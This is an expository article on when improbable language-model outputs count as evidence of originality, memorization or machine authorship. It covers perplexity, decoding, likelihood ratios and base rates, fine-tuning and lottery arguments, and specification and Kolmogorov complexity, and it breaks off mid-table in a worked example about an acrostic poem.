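# When Improbable Model Outputs Count as Evidence of Originality, Memorization or Design

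## How a language model gives a text a probability

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text, in most cases by predicting each small piece of a text from the pieces before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write by repeatedly making these predictions and picking from them. The same program can also score an existing text, and people offer these scores as evidence that the text is original, copied or written by a machine. The last of these is a claim of design in a narrow sense, meaning that an identifiable process, such as a language model or a watermarking scheme, produced the text and left a detectable pattern in it. A watermarking scheme is a rule that tilts a model's word choices so that a later test can recognise them.

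A language model gives almost every text longer than a few sentences a minuscule probability. It is easy to misjudge whether that low probability is evidence of originality, memorization or design, partly because people use "the probability of the text" to mean several different numbers.

### Tokens and the product rule

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which developers set before they train the model. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, " the" with its leading space is token 290 and " token" is token 6602, according to Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026). A small open model used in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, and its tokens average 4.79 characters in English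 web text.

At each position in a text, the model uses the preceding tokens to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. It exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of all the results. This gives a set of probabilities that sum to 1, called the next-token distribution. Exponentials are always positive, so even an absurd continuation has a probability above zero.

The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication. For a text of n tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ:

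P(text) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". If there is a prompt, every factor is also conditional on it, so the prompt can greatly change a text's probability. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, point out that a capable chat model will repeat almost any passage when the prompt contains the passage and asks for it back. The same passage could be extremely improbable after an empty prompt.

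### Surprisal and perplexity

Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward, so researchers take logarithms. The surprisal of a token or a text is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the surprisals of the tokens add up to the surprisal of the text:

surprisal(text) = −ln P(text) = −ln P(t₁) − ln P(t₂ | t₁) − …

Surprisal is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.45 as the next token after the first three words, the surprisal is 0.8 nats, compared with 3 nats if the probability is 0.05.

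Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

perplexity = exp(surprisal(text) / n), so P(text) = perplexity⁻ⁿ

A perplexity of 10 means that each token in the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a random draw from ten equally likely tokens. The lower the perplexity, the more predictable the text. Average surprisal is also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes it as a common measure for comparing developers' models.

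In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to score 925 human-written stories from Reddit. The stories averaged 2.56 nats per token, a perplexity of about 13. Llama was the reference model here, meaning the model that scores a text, whether or not it also wrote it.

A text's probability depends on the reference model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the scores of 13 OpenAI models on one fixed set of code that the company had kept out of training. Since February 2026 the log-perplexity of that code has fallen by about 0.156 a year. At that rate, a passage of 300 average tokens becomes about 10²⁰ times as probable in a year. Perplexities from models with different tokenizers are in different units, so Scheibner and colleagues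 convert their figures to characters before comparing models.

### Decoding changes the probability

Decoding is the rule for choosing a token from a next-token distribution. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) pictures a line of length 1 cut into pieces, one per candidate token, each as long as the token's probability. Plain sampling picks a point on the line uniformly at random and writes the token whose piece contains it. Greedy decoding always writes the token with the longest piece.

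Other sampling rules change the probabilities before a token is drawn. Sampling with a temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most probable tokens, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Top-p or nucleus sampling, a variant that *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.9, so the number of tokens kept varies from step to step.

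Suppose that after "I really like" only four continuations were possible, with made-up probabilities in the first column of figures:

| Next word | Plain sampling (T = 1) | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k with k = 2 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chocolate | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1 |
| music | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0 |
| it | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| gravel | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

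Every column uses the same model. These modest differences compound over a long text. A text that took a leading word like "chocolate" at each of 300 steps would be about 10³⁸ times as probable at temperature 0.5 as at temperature 1. Under top-k with k = 2, a single "gravel" anywhere makes a text impossible. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, as Cooper and colleagues note, because it gives one continuation of a given prompt probability 1 and every other text probability 0.

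A text has a probability at each temperature, and Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, estimated the temperature at which that probability peaks. The study used 300 texts from each of nine collections, nearly all of them human writing. The average peak temperature ranged from 0.92 for Python code to 1.10 for jokes and news. Human text is therefore most probable at temperatures near 1, which leave the model's own distribution nearly unchanged.

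### A paragraph of 300 tokens

If a paragraph of 300 tokens (around 240 English words) has a perplexity of 10 under the model and settings that produced it, its probability is 10⁻³⁰⁰.

If the model is run again with the same prompt, it will produce a different paragraph with a probability that is also about 10⁻³⁰⁰, because long samples from one process nearly always have close to the same average surprisal (information theorists call the collection of such samples the typical set). Their probabilities can still differ by a large factor. At a perplexity of 9.5, the paragraph would be some five million times as probable as at 10. But any ordinary paragraph of that length is very improbable, even without odd word choices. Aboulalaâ considers a text made only of the model's most probable word at each step, with that word always at a probability of 0.45. After just 100 steps, the probability of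 sampling that text is about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

The figure of 10 is a reasonable estimate for a model fresh from its basic training, but much too high for most chatbots. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens while a model writes. For long outputs, it roughly equals the perplexity of the model's own text. Training a basic model to be an assistant cut the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall. In one set of models writing stories, it fell from 4.05 to 2.17. At a perplexity of 2.17, a 300-token paragraph has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰¹. This is 10¹⁹⁹ times the figure in the example, but still far too small for anyone to see the same paragraph twice.

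### Three probabilities for one paragraph

The figure of 10⁻³⁰⁰ is the probability of the paragraph, assuming that this model wrote it from this prompt with these settings. An outsider examining a suspicious essay seldom knows the model, the prompt or the settings.

The probability of a text under human writing is a different quantity. Aboulalaâ defines it as the share that a given passage makes up of all passages of its length in the language. Analysts cannot estimate this share by counting, because nearly every new paragraph has never occurred before, so they use a reference model instead. Zhong and colleagues and Scheibner and colleagues both explain that the average surprisal of human text under any model is at least as large as its average surprisal under the true distribution. Human text is therefore more predictable, on average, than the model's score indicates.

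A reference model's score reflects the probability that model gives a text, but people often take it for the probability that another model or a person would write the text. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to score personal narratives by people and rewrites of them by newer systems. The originals had an average perplexity of 22.8, and GPT-5.4's rewrites 17.7. For a 300-token text, these perplexities correspond to GPT-2 probabilities of roughly 10⁻⁴⁰⁷ and 10⁻³⁷⁴. The gap is informative, but neither figure is the probability that GPT-5.4 or a person would write the text.

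A text's probability can also be calculated under the hypothesis of random typing. On a keyboard of 26 letters and a space, 300 tokens at 4.79 characters each take 1,437 keystrokes, and a given sequence has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁵⁷. If the process instead draws whole tokens from the vocabulary of 100,278, the probability is about 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰. The two figures differ by more than 500 orders of magnitude because the probability depends on what the random process draws from. A language model would give any readable paragraph a much higher probability than either figure, whoever or whatever wrote it.

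### Terms for weighing evidence

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one seen, if some null hypothesis is true. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses about 3% of the time, so 60 heads has a p-value of about 0.03. The paragraph's 10⁻³⁰⁰ is the probability of one exact text. It is not a p-value, because nobody has said which other texts would count as at least as extreme.

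A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 40.0 ± 19.3 for human texts and 30.2 ± 12.2 for machine texts, on 200 samples. If both sets followed bell curves with those spreads (a rough assumption, since perplexities tend to have a long upper tail), the likelihood ratio for a score of 30 would be about 1.8 in favor of machine text.

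Bayes' rule says what to do with that ratio. In its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, which is how common the property is among the cases tested. If 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-made, the base rate is 10% and the starting odds are 1 to 9. A perplexity of 30 multiplies those odds by 1.8, which makes them 1 to 5, or a probability of about 17% that the essay is machine-made.

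The false positive rate is the share of cases without the property that a test flags anyway. If a detector flags 9 of the 900 human essays and 80 of the 100 machine-made ones, its false positive rate is 1%, and 80 of its 89 flags are right. If only one of 1,000 essays is machine-made, the same detector will flag about ten human essays and at most one machine-made essay, though its false positive rate is still 1%. That rate describes what happens to human essays, as does a p-value computed on the hypothesis that a person wrote the text. Neither gives the probability that a flagged essay came from a machine, which also depends on the base rate of machine-made essays and the share of them that the test catches.

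### What each claim has to beat

The alternative to the claim that a text is machine-made is that a plausible human author wrote it, meaning someone writing in the same genre and language and at the same level of skill. The comparison has to be this specific because formulaic human prose also scores as predictable. Likelihood ratios against random typing are enormous, but they don't help determine whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

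The alternative to copying is that the same words would have appeared anyway. They may be a stock phrase, the obvious continuation, or something both writers took from a common source. To test whether a model has copied a text from its training data, Cooper and colleagues set a baseline using comparable texts known to be absent from that data. The probability the model gives a training text indicates memorization only if it is higher than the text's general predictability explains.

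Originality is the hardest of the three to state as a hypothesis. An improbable text might be original, but it might also be noise, which any model produces at a high enough temperature, or a copy of an obscure source that the person checking does not have. There is also some evidence against using surprisal to measure creative quality. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports human ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by models. Perplexity correlated weakly with the ratings, with readers rating the more predictable stories slightly higher.

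## The lottery objection and why improbability alone proves nothing

Faced with a number like 10⁻³⁰⁰, people often reason as follows:

1. If chance produced this output, the output was extremely improbable.
2. Things that improbable do not happen by chance.
3. So chance did not produce this output.

"Chance" here means whatever ordinary process the arguer wants to rule out, such as a fair coin, a person writing without help, or a model that was never trained on the text it reproduced.

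The lottery objection is that an outcome's improbability alone doesn't show that it didn't happen by chance. It gets its name because somebody has to win a lottery, however poor each ticket's chances. Similarly, any particular sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so something that improbable happens by chance every time anyone makes 100 tosses. A rule of rejecting chance whenever the exact outcome had a probability below 10⁻³⁰ would have a false positive rate of 100% for these tosses.

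We cannot rule out chance just because it was very unlikely to produce an outcome, since the outcome may have been just as unlikely on every other hypothesis. The mistake is tempting because it resembles the valid argument that if chance could not have produced an outcome, it did not.

The objection can be taken too far. Bostrom's *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* (2002) compares winning a billion-ticket lottery to winning three 1,000-ticket lotteries. Both results have a probability of one in a billion, but only the triple win makes people suspect fraud.

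### Rival explanations

Suppose the 100 tosses alternate HTHTHT… throughout. That sequence is exactly as improbable as any irregular one, yet hardly anybody would attribute it to chance. In *A strike against a striking principle*, Baras (2019) uses "striking principle" for the view that such facts call for explanation and so give us reason to doubt that they are due to chance.

*Calling for Explanation* (2020) develops a proposal by the philosopher George Schlesinger about what distinguishes facts that call for explanation. In 20 rolls of a fair die, the sequence 12345612345612345612 is just as probable as 21454523332651115654. But far fewer sequences are orderly than messy, so the probability of getting some orderly sequence is tiny. The proposal depends on a fair choice of the type of outcome, such as "orderly sequence", and that choice is hard to make after seeing the result. William Dembski's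 design inference in biology has the same difficulty.

Whether an improbable sequence is evidence against fair tossing also depends on the rival hypotheses. Suppose there was one chance in a million, before the tosses, that the person tossing the coin would fake the results by alternating heads and tails. Such a faker would start with heads half the time, so the sequence HTHTHT… has a probability of 0.5 if the results are fake. That is about 6 × 10²⁹ times its probability under fair tossing. Even after multiplying by the starting odds of one in a million, the odds are about 6 × 10²³ to 1 that the results are fake.

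We could also explain a messy sequence by supposing that a faker had planned exactly that list. That would make the list certain, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2¹⁰⁰. But a faker could have planned any of 2¹⁰⁰ lists, and nothing favored this one beforehand, so the prior probability of this hypothesis is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times that of faking in general. The two factors cancel, and the odds that the results are fake stay at one in a million. Tailoring a hypothesis to the evidence makes it fit perfectly but lowers its prior probability.

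### The universe as a lottery

Philosophers have argued about the lottery objection mostly in cosmology. Life seems to depend on physical constants lying within narrow ranges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning*, if the strong nuclear force had been more than about 50% stronger relative to electromagnetism, almost all hydrogen would have burned up in the very early universe. Some philosophers infer that somebody designed the universe, and others infer that there are many universes with different constants.

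The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought there was nothing to explain. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, he wrote that any complex historical outcome is absurdly unlikely, "but something has to happen". Carlson and Olsson (1998) defend a similar view in *Is our existence in need of further explanation?* They argue that evolution sufficiently explains the presence of rational beings, and that even if their presence is surprising, its "surprise value" does not pass to the features of the cosmos that made it possible.

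Peter van Inwagen answered this kind of reasoning with a story. You must draw one straw from a bundle of 1,048,576, and unless you draw the shortest, you will be killed before you can notice. You draw and find yourself alive, holding the shortest straw. Van Inwagen thinks you should conclude that somebody rigged the draw, and that it would be silly to say only that you had to draw some straw. Derek Parfit gives a similar example in *Why anything?* (London Review of Books, 1998), a lottery with 1,000 possible results, only one of which would save a life. If that result came up, Parfit would be almost certain that the lottery was rigged.

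Carlson and Olsson object that the straw lottery differs from the cosmos, and Bostrom takes up three of their points:

- **Prior probability.** Whether you should believe in a secret benefactor depends on how plausible one was beforehand. Bostrom grants this, and adds that van Inwagen never meant the story to settle it.
- **Known causes.** We know roughly how life evolved. If you knew that you drew the shortest straw because you drank exactly two pints of Guinness the night before, you would hardly infer that somebody had arranged the drinks. Bostrom replies that rigging is implausible in this case only because nobody could have foreseen such a chain of causes. If each straw lay at the end of its own railway line, a benefactor could simply have put you on the right train, however long the journey.
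- **No advance description.** Nobody could have named life as a possible outcome before there was life. Bostrom imagines a person who has been unconscious since the beginning of time, and whom a machine will wake only if it picks the shortest straw. On waking, should this person find the draw surprising? Bostrom thinks so, but admits that the case is less clear than van Inwagen's.

John Leslie also thinks fine-tuning needs explaining, but he concedes that improbable events in general do not. He thinks the difference with fine-tuning is that one "glimpses some tidy way in which it might be explained".

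Paul Horwich made this idea precise. In Bostrom's summary, a fact E is surprising if it was very improbable, if learning it greatly lowers the probability of our assumptions about the circumstances, and if some alternative view of the circumstances makes E nearly certain. The alternative must also have been improbable beforehand, but not too improbable. Schlesinger's counterexample is a tornado that touches down in three places and destroys three houses, which turn out to be the only buildings one person owns. This is surprising even though no neat explanation is apparent. The example is a fair objection to a theory of surprise but a weaker one to a theory of evidence, because without a rival explanation people rightly go on believing that the tornado hit those houses by chance.

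Bostrom objects that the appeal to surprise assumes what it should prove. With suitably chosen probabilities, a universe containing only some particular pattern of radiation would count as surprising too. To treat life differently, one has to argue that the rival explanation makes life, but not the radiation pattern, probable. Anyone who has that argument can put the probabilities directly into Bayes' rule and doesn't need the notion of surprise.

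Baras goes further in *A strike against a striking principle*, concluding that there is not sufficient reason to accept the principle at all. *Introducing an idea*, the first chapter of a later book by Baras, promises to show that everybody should forget the idea that some facts call for explanation. One of its examples is a talk Baras gave at which the projector failed, the administrator who could have helped was off sick, and security staff then evacuated the building. It was hard not to feel that the universe was making a point, but Baras considers that feeling irrational. These doubts apply to the claim that a fact must have some explanation, whatever it may be, and comparing two stated hypotheses doesn't require that claim.

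### The comparative argument

Cory Juhl's different objection to fine-tuning arguments for a designer is that almost anything larger than microscopic is "causally ramified", meaning that it depends on a large and varied collection of independent facts. Life is causally ramified, so we should expect it to depend delicately on the physical constants. A pebble in the back yard also depends delicately on them, but nobody treats the pebble as evidence of a designer.

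Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, replies with the example of a monkey at a typewriter that types the 5,020 letters of the first canto of Dante's *Inferno* without a mistake. On a keyboard of 26 letters, that sequence has a probability of about 10⁻⁷¹⁰³, the same as any gibberish of equal length. But Dante's text is much more probable if somebody interfered with the monkey or the typewriter, which isn't true of most gibberish. As for the pebble, Fumagalli suggests that intelligent life has a value that pebbles lack. This suggestion helps most if the rival explanation is a designer who cares about such value. What it adds to the case for many universes is less clear.

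In Fumagalli's comparative version of the fine-tuning argument, fine-tuning is much more probable if the constants did not arise purely by chance than if they did, so we should reject pure chance. This inference is too hasty because "not chance" covers designers, many universes and physical theories that nobody has thought of yet, and these give the evidence very different probabilities. An absurd hypothesis can also make the evidence highly probable. Fumagalli's example is the hypothesis that an invisible magician chose the result of ten dice rolls, which would explain any result but is no more plausible for doing so.

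For a text, the repaired argument is:

1. The text is much more probable on hypothesis A than on hypothesis B.
2. A was not too improbable beforehand, compared with B, and nobody tailored it to the text.
3. So the text favors A over B, and if the likelihood ratio outweighs the starting odds against A, then A is now the more probable of the two.

### A ratio of 10²⁰

Suppose that either a certain language model or a person wrote a 300-token text. The text has a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰ under that model and 10⁻³²⁰ under a second model that stands in for human writing (detectors differ in which stand-in they use). Neither probability is evidence by itself, but the likelihood ratio is 10²⁰ in favor of the first model having written the text. Even if only one text in a billion came from that model, the odds would be 10¹¹ to 1 that this one did.

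The same comparison looks much less impressive in perplexities. The text has a perplexity of 10 under the model and about 11.7 under the stand-in, a difference of 0.15 nats per token. Suppose people choose a certain word in a certain place 10% of the time, and the stand-in gives it a probability of 8.6%. That is a small error for a model of human writing. But if the stand-in underestimates by the same proportion at all 300 tokens, its probability for the whole text is too low by a factor of 10²⁰.

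Random errors would not matter much. If the stand-in's surprisals were typically off by half a nat per token, in either direction and independently of each other, the total would typically be off by about 9 nats. That is a factor of several thousand, far too small to overturn a ratio of 10²⁰. Errors in the same direction throughout a text are more serious, and they may occur when the stand-in has seen little writing of that kind. They also tend to count against the human author, since imperfect models overstate the surprisal of human text on average. The entire gap in this example is about as large as the yearly improvement that Cotra and colleagues found in OpenAI's models.

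Dorst and Dorst (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Divine Indifference*, work out how this kind of uncertainty affects a likelihood ratio. They ask whether the fact that life requires such narrow ranges is evidence for a designer. The answer depends on what one expects of a designer, and they consider two probability distributions for those expectations. The first gives the observed narrowness a probability more than 50 orders of magnitude higher than the second does. Somebody unsure which is right should average the two probabilities, weighted by credence, and the larger one dominates the average unless its weight is almost zero. To resist their conclusion, a skeptic would have to think the first distribution is less likely to be right than a fair coin is to land heads 175 times in a row.

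The same averaging applies to the stand-in. Suppose an analyst trusts it but gives some small credence to another description of human writing, under which the text has a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰, the same as under the model:

| Credence in the other description | Averaged probability under human writing | Likelihood ratio for the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻³²⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| One in a million | 10⁻³⁰⁶ | 1,000,000 |
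| 1% | 10⁻³⁰² | 100 |

An analyst who is 99% sure of the stand-in has a ratio of 100 instead of 10²⁰. If the other description gave the text a probability of 10⁻²⁹⁵, a 1% credence in it would even reverse the result, favoring a human author by 1,000 to 1. Hypothesis A needs the same adjustment when the analyst is guessing at the prompt or the settings.

### Many universes and many samples

How the text came to our attention also matters, and the philosophical debate about many universes helps explain why.

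Ian Hacking described a gambler who walks into a room, sees a double six and concludes that there have probably been many rolls that night. Hacking called this mistake the inverse gambler's fallacy. The roll the gambler saw had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six however many came before it, even though 100 rolls have about a 94% chance of including at least one. Roger White argues that people make the same mistake when they infer many universes from fine-tuning. If each universe gets its constants independently, having more universes makes it more probable that some universe permits life, but not that this one does. White argues that we should reason from the most specific evidence we have, which is that this universe permits life.

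P. J. McGrath replies with a different version of the casino example, in which the gambler waits outside and is called in only when somebody rolls a double six. The double six then gives him a reason to believe there have been many rolls. McGrath thinks our position is similar, since we could not have found ourselves in a lifeless universe. White answers that we were not disembodied spirits waiting for a suitable universe to come along. Peter Epstein responds that we were also not spirits watching this particular universe and hoping it would be suitable.

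Bostrom also replies to White with an argument from symmetry. White accepts that "some universe permits life" would support the hypothesis of many universes, but denies that "this universe permits life" does. On White's view, then, learning that the life-permitting universe is ours must cancel the support. Learning that it was any other universe would have to increase the support, and Bostrom can find nothing about our universe that would justify the difference.

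The dispute is still open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists recent defenses of White's demand that we use the most specific evidence available. It also lists a 2022 theorem by Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell, who show that a wide class of rules for reasoning about one's own location gives at least some support to the hypothesis that there are many universes. Simon Friederich suspects that the question may have no determinate answer.

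For language models it usually does have one, because somebody knows how the text was picked. Suppose a user posts a story by a model, and only one in 1,000 of the model's outputs would be as good. If the user generated one story and posted it, the probability of seeing something this good was 0.1%. If the user generated 1,000 and posted the best, it was about 63%. But if the user promised beforehand to post the first of the 1,000, it was 0.1% again, and White is right that the other 999 stories are irrelevant.

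Bostrom draws the same distinction with an angel waiting for news of the creation. If a messenger reports on whichever universe he happened to look at, the angel has no reason to think there are many. But if the messenger went looking for a universe with observers in it, and such universes are rare, his success is evidence that there were many to search. The angel's evidence therefore includes how the messenger came to make the report as well as its content.

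The effect on an exact text can be calculated. If p is the text's probability in a single draw, N the number of draws, and F the share of the model's outputs that the user would rank below it, then, ignoring ties:

P(the user posts this text) = N × p × Fᴺ⁻¹

When only the best of 1,000 draws is posted, a story better than 99.9% of the model's outputs (F = 0.999) is about 370 times as likely to be posted as it would be from a single draw. For a story better than only half of them (F = 0.5), the factor is about 10⁻²⁹⁸. Selecting from N draws can never raise a text's probability by more than a factor of N, so a text with a probability of around 10⁻³⁰⁰ remains extremely improbable. But selection greatly increases the probability of good outputs relative to ordinary ones, so a posted masterpiece is poor evidence of what the model usually writes.

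People can select for things other than quality. If a machine-written essay passes a detector 5% of the time, a student who generates 100 independent versions has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one through. A pass is then weak evidence of who wrote the essay. Accusers can select too. A teacher who checks 1,000 honest essays and reports only the most suspicious has about a 63% chance of finding one with a p-value of 0.001 or less. That p-value is ordinary for the lowest of 1,000, though it looks like strong evidence against the student when reported alone.

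### Where the analogy breaks

In cosmology, even the probability of the evidence under chance is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several ways to interpret it. If the laws of physics define what is physically possible, other constants were never possible, so the actual ones had a probability of 1. If any real number was possible and all were equally probable, every finite range has probability zero, however wide. If the probabilities describe what a rational person should expect, that person has to set aside the knowledge that life exists, and it is unclear what they would still know.

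Fumagalli thinks these problems are manageable. Physical theory can supply limits for the constants, for instance, because the standard models are mathematically well defined only up to the Planck scale. Landsman (2015) is less hopeful, concluding in *The Fine-Tuning Argument* that fine-tuning supports neither a designer nor many universes. Elliott Sober objects to the design explanation because we have no experience of cosmic designers from which to predict what one would do.

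A language model is much more like the coin than the cosmos. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the settings can calculate the probability of the text and run the model again to see what else it writes. The company that runs it may also have a record of how many samples the user drew. Human writing falls between the coin and the cosmos. Nobody can compute the distribution from which a particular person writes, but people have written millions of texts, so an analyst can at least test a substitute for that distribution on them and count how often it is wrong.

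## The specification problem and patterns noticed after the fact

A pattern someone finds by looking at an output is weaker evidence than one they named beforehand, because a reader can settle on any of a great many patterns. The initials of a poem's lines might spell the poet's name or an enemy's name, or run in alphabetical order. Each is very improbable, but a determined reader is much more likely to find at least one pattern of this kind. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the specification, meaning the pattern or event someone offers as evidence, and on how they chose it.

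### The lottery president's wife

*Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (Gurevich and Passmore, 2011) describes a hypothetical Georgia state lottery run by a man named John. About 4 million people buy more than 10 million tickets. John's wife, Donna, buys three and wins. When the local media allege corruption, John answers that somebody had to win, and that nobody would have complained if a stranger had won with three tickets, which was just as unlikely.

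John is right about the chances, but the event to test is that a close relative or friend of the organizer wins. If John has 30 close relatives and friends, and each holds three tickets, the probability of that event is about 90 in 10 million, or 1 in 110,000. This is 30 times the probability of Donna's winning, but still small. If a dentist from Macon had won, we could have said that a dentist from Macon was very unlikely to win. But there are so many such descriptions that every possible winner fits several.

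This test is based on Cournot's principle, named after the nineteenth-century writer Antoine Cournot. The principle is that an event with a very small probability will, for practical purposes, certainly not happen. The mathematician Émile Borel called it the single law of chance. Taken literally, it is false, for the reason given in the lottery objection. Gurevich and Passmore therefore state two conditions that people usually leave implicit: somebody specifies the event before the trial, and the trial takes place only once. To use the principle as a test, we reject the null hypothesis if an event specified in advance happens despite having a negligible probability under that hypothesis. Ronald Fisher's significance tests, which use p-values, are based on this idea.

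Nobody specified Donna's win before the draw, so this strict form of Cournot's principle doesn't apply to it. Gurevich and Passmore replace it with a broader "bridge principle", which only requires the event to be specified independently of the outcome.

### Three ways to earn a specification

It is safest to name the event in advance. If a man draws the king of spades from a deck, nobody is surprised, but if he first announces that he will draw it, we suspect a trick. Watermarks, which a later section covers, work this way because the developer fixes a secret key before the model writes anything.

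Somebody can also name the event after it happens, provided they don't know the outcome. If the man draws a card and a friend who has not seen it and has had no contact with him then names it correctly, this is as surprising as a correct prediction. An analyst of texts can get the same protection by choosing which features to count before opening the disputed essay, even if the student wrote it a year ago.

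The third and most contentious way is to describe the event very briefly. Suppose a coin lands heads 40 times in a row and then tails. Nobody predicted this, and the sequence has the same probability as any other sequence of 41 tosses, 2⁻⁴¹, but most people would suspect cheating. Gurevich and Passmore explain this suspicion by arguing that some descriptions are so short that somebody could naturally have written them ahead of time.

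The number 41 comes from a real case. Nicholas Caputo, a Democrat and the clerk of Essex County, New Jersey, conducted the drawings for the top line of the ballot, and Democrats won 40 of 41. The short description "the Democrats lost at most once" covers 42 of the 2⁴¹ possible sequences, so with fair draws between two parties its probability is about 1 in 50 billion.

A short description often has to be less specific than the facts would allow. In another of their examples, officials draw 50 prospective jurors at random from a million adults, and seven turn out to belong to the only Facebook group discussing the case, a group of about 100 people. The probability of seven or more is around 10⁻²⁰. Gurevich and Passmore instead test the event that at least two belong to the group, which has a probability of about 1 in 80,000. This event is some 15 orders of magnitude more probable, but "at least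 two" is a much shorter formula in the logic they use, and it doesn't take the number seven from the result.

### Counting the simple patterns

To use brevity as a criterion, we need to measure it. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written C(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A short program can print a thousand zeros. But most strings of a thousand bits have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such strings and fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits.

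Shen (2009) proposes in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* that we reject a hypothesis when we observe a simple event that has a negligible probability under it. Tails on the first toss of a coin would not justify rejection because, although simple, it is not improbable. Neither would a typical list of a thousand results, which is improbable but not simple.

This rule allows for some patterns that nobody had thought of. Suppose a sequence of a thousand bits looks random until somebody points out that every third bit alternates between 0 and 1. Shen thinks we would then rightly stop believing that the coin was fair, because the pattern is so simple that we could have thought of it beforehand. There are few simple events, so if each has a tiny probability, the probability that at least one of them happens is tiny too. We can specify the event "some simple and very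 improbable event happens" before the experiment.

Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, turn the count into a formula. Statisticians have long used the Bonferroni correction: if any of k patterns would have impressed us equally, and each has probability p, we should multiply p by k. An event A belongs to a family of about 2 to the power C(A) events that are at least as simple, so

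effective p-value = 2^C(A) × Pr[A]

An event with a complexity of 100 bits and a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ has an effective p-value of 2⁻⁹⁰⁰. One with a complexity of 1,000 bits and a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ has an effective p-value of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so it is stronger evidence against chance, even though its description is ten times as long.

For one exact sequence of n fair tosses, the effective p-value is 2 to the power −(n − C(x)). The difference n − C(x) is the sequence's randomness deficiency, the number of bits by which we can compress it. *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design* (Devine, 2018) gives the example of 200 heads in a row. Describing that sequence takes about 8 bits for the number 200 and a few more for the instruction to repeat, so the deficiency is close to 192 bits. A messy sequence has a deficiency near zero and an effective p-value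 near 1, so it is no evidence against a fair coin.

Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, reaches a similar result through betting, using an example by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. The ruling party wins 30 consecutive elections with between 99 and 100 percent of the vote, and in every second election the first digit after the decimal point matches the corresponding digit of π. If these digits were random, the 15 matches would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. A government that stands by its claim of fair elections should accept any bet at fair odds, but probably no one would have thought to bet on π beforehand.

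Gács's answer, which goes back to Laplace, is to make all the regular bets at once. The gambler stakes 2^−K(x) dollars on every possible outcome x, where K is a version of Kolmogorov complexity in which no program is the beginning of another. That restriction keeps the total stake to at most a dollar. If the digits follow π, the gambler wins 10¹⁵ dollars, halved for each bit it takes to program the pattern, without having named π in advance.

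### A name in the initials

Suppose the first letters of a 12-line poem spell WILLIAM BLAKE. If each line were equally likely to begin with any of the 26 letters, independently of the other lines, the probability of this would be 26⁻¹², or about 10⁻¹⁷.

But nobody named Blake in advance, and we would have been just as impressed by PHILIP LARKIN, or by the name of the poet's sister or a prime minister. Suppose a million 12-letter names would have impressed us. We might also have read the letters upwards, or taken the last letter of each line or the first letter of every second word. It seems fair to allow for ten such ways of reading.

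Initial letters aren't uniform either. Many English lines begin with T, A or W, and few with X or Z. Names also tend to avoid the rare letters. If the letters of a typical name begin lines twice as often as 1 time in 26, an accidental match is 2¹² times as probable. With these guesses the calculation is:

| Allowance | Multiply by | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| This name, read downwards, uniform letters | – | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
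| Other names | 1,000,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Other ways of reading | 10 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Uneven initial letters | 4,096 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

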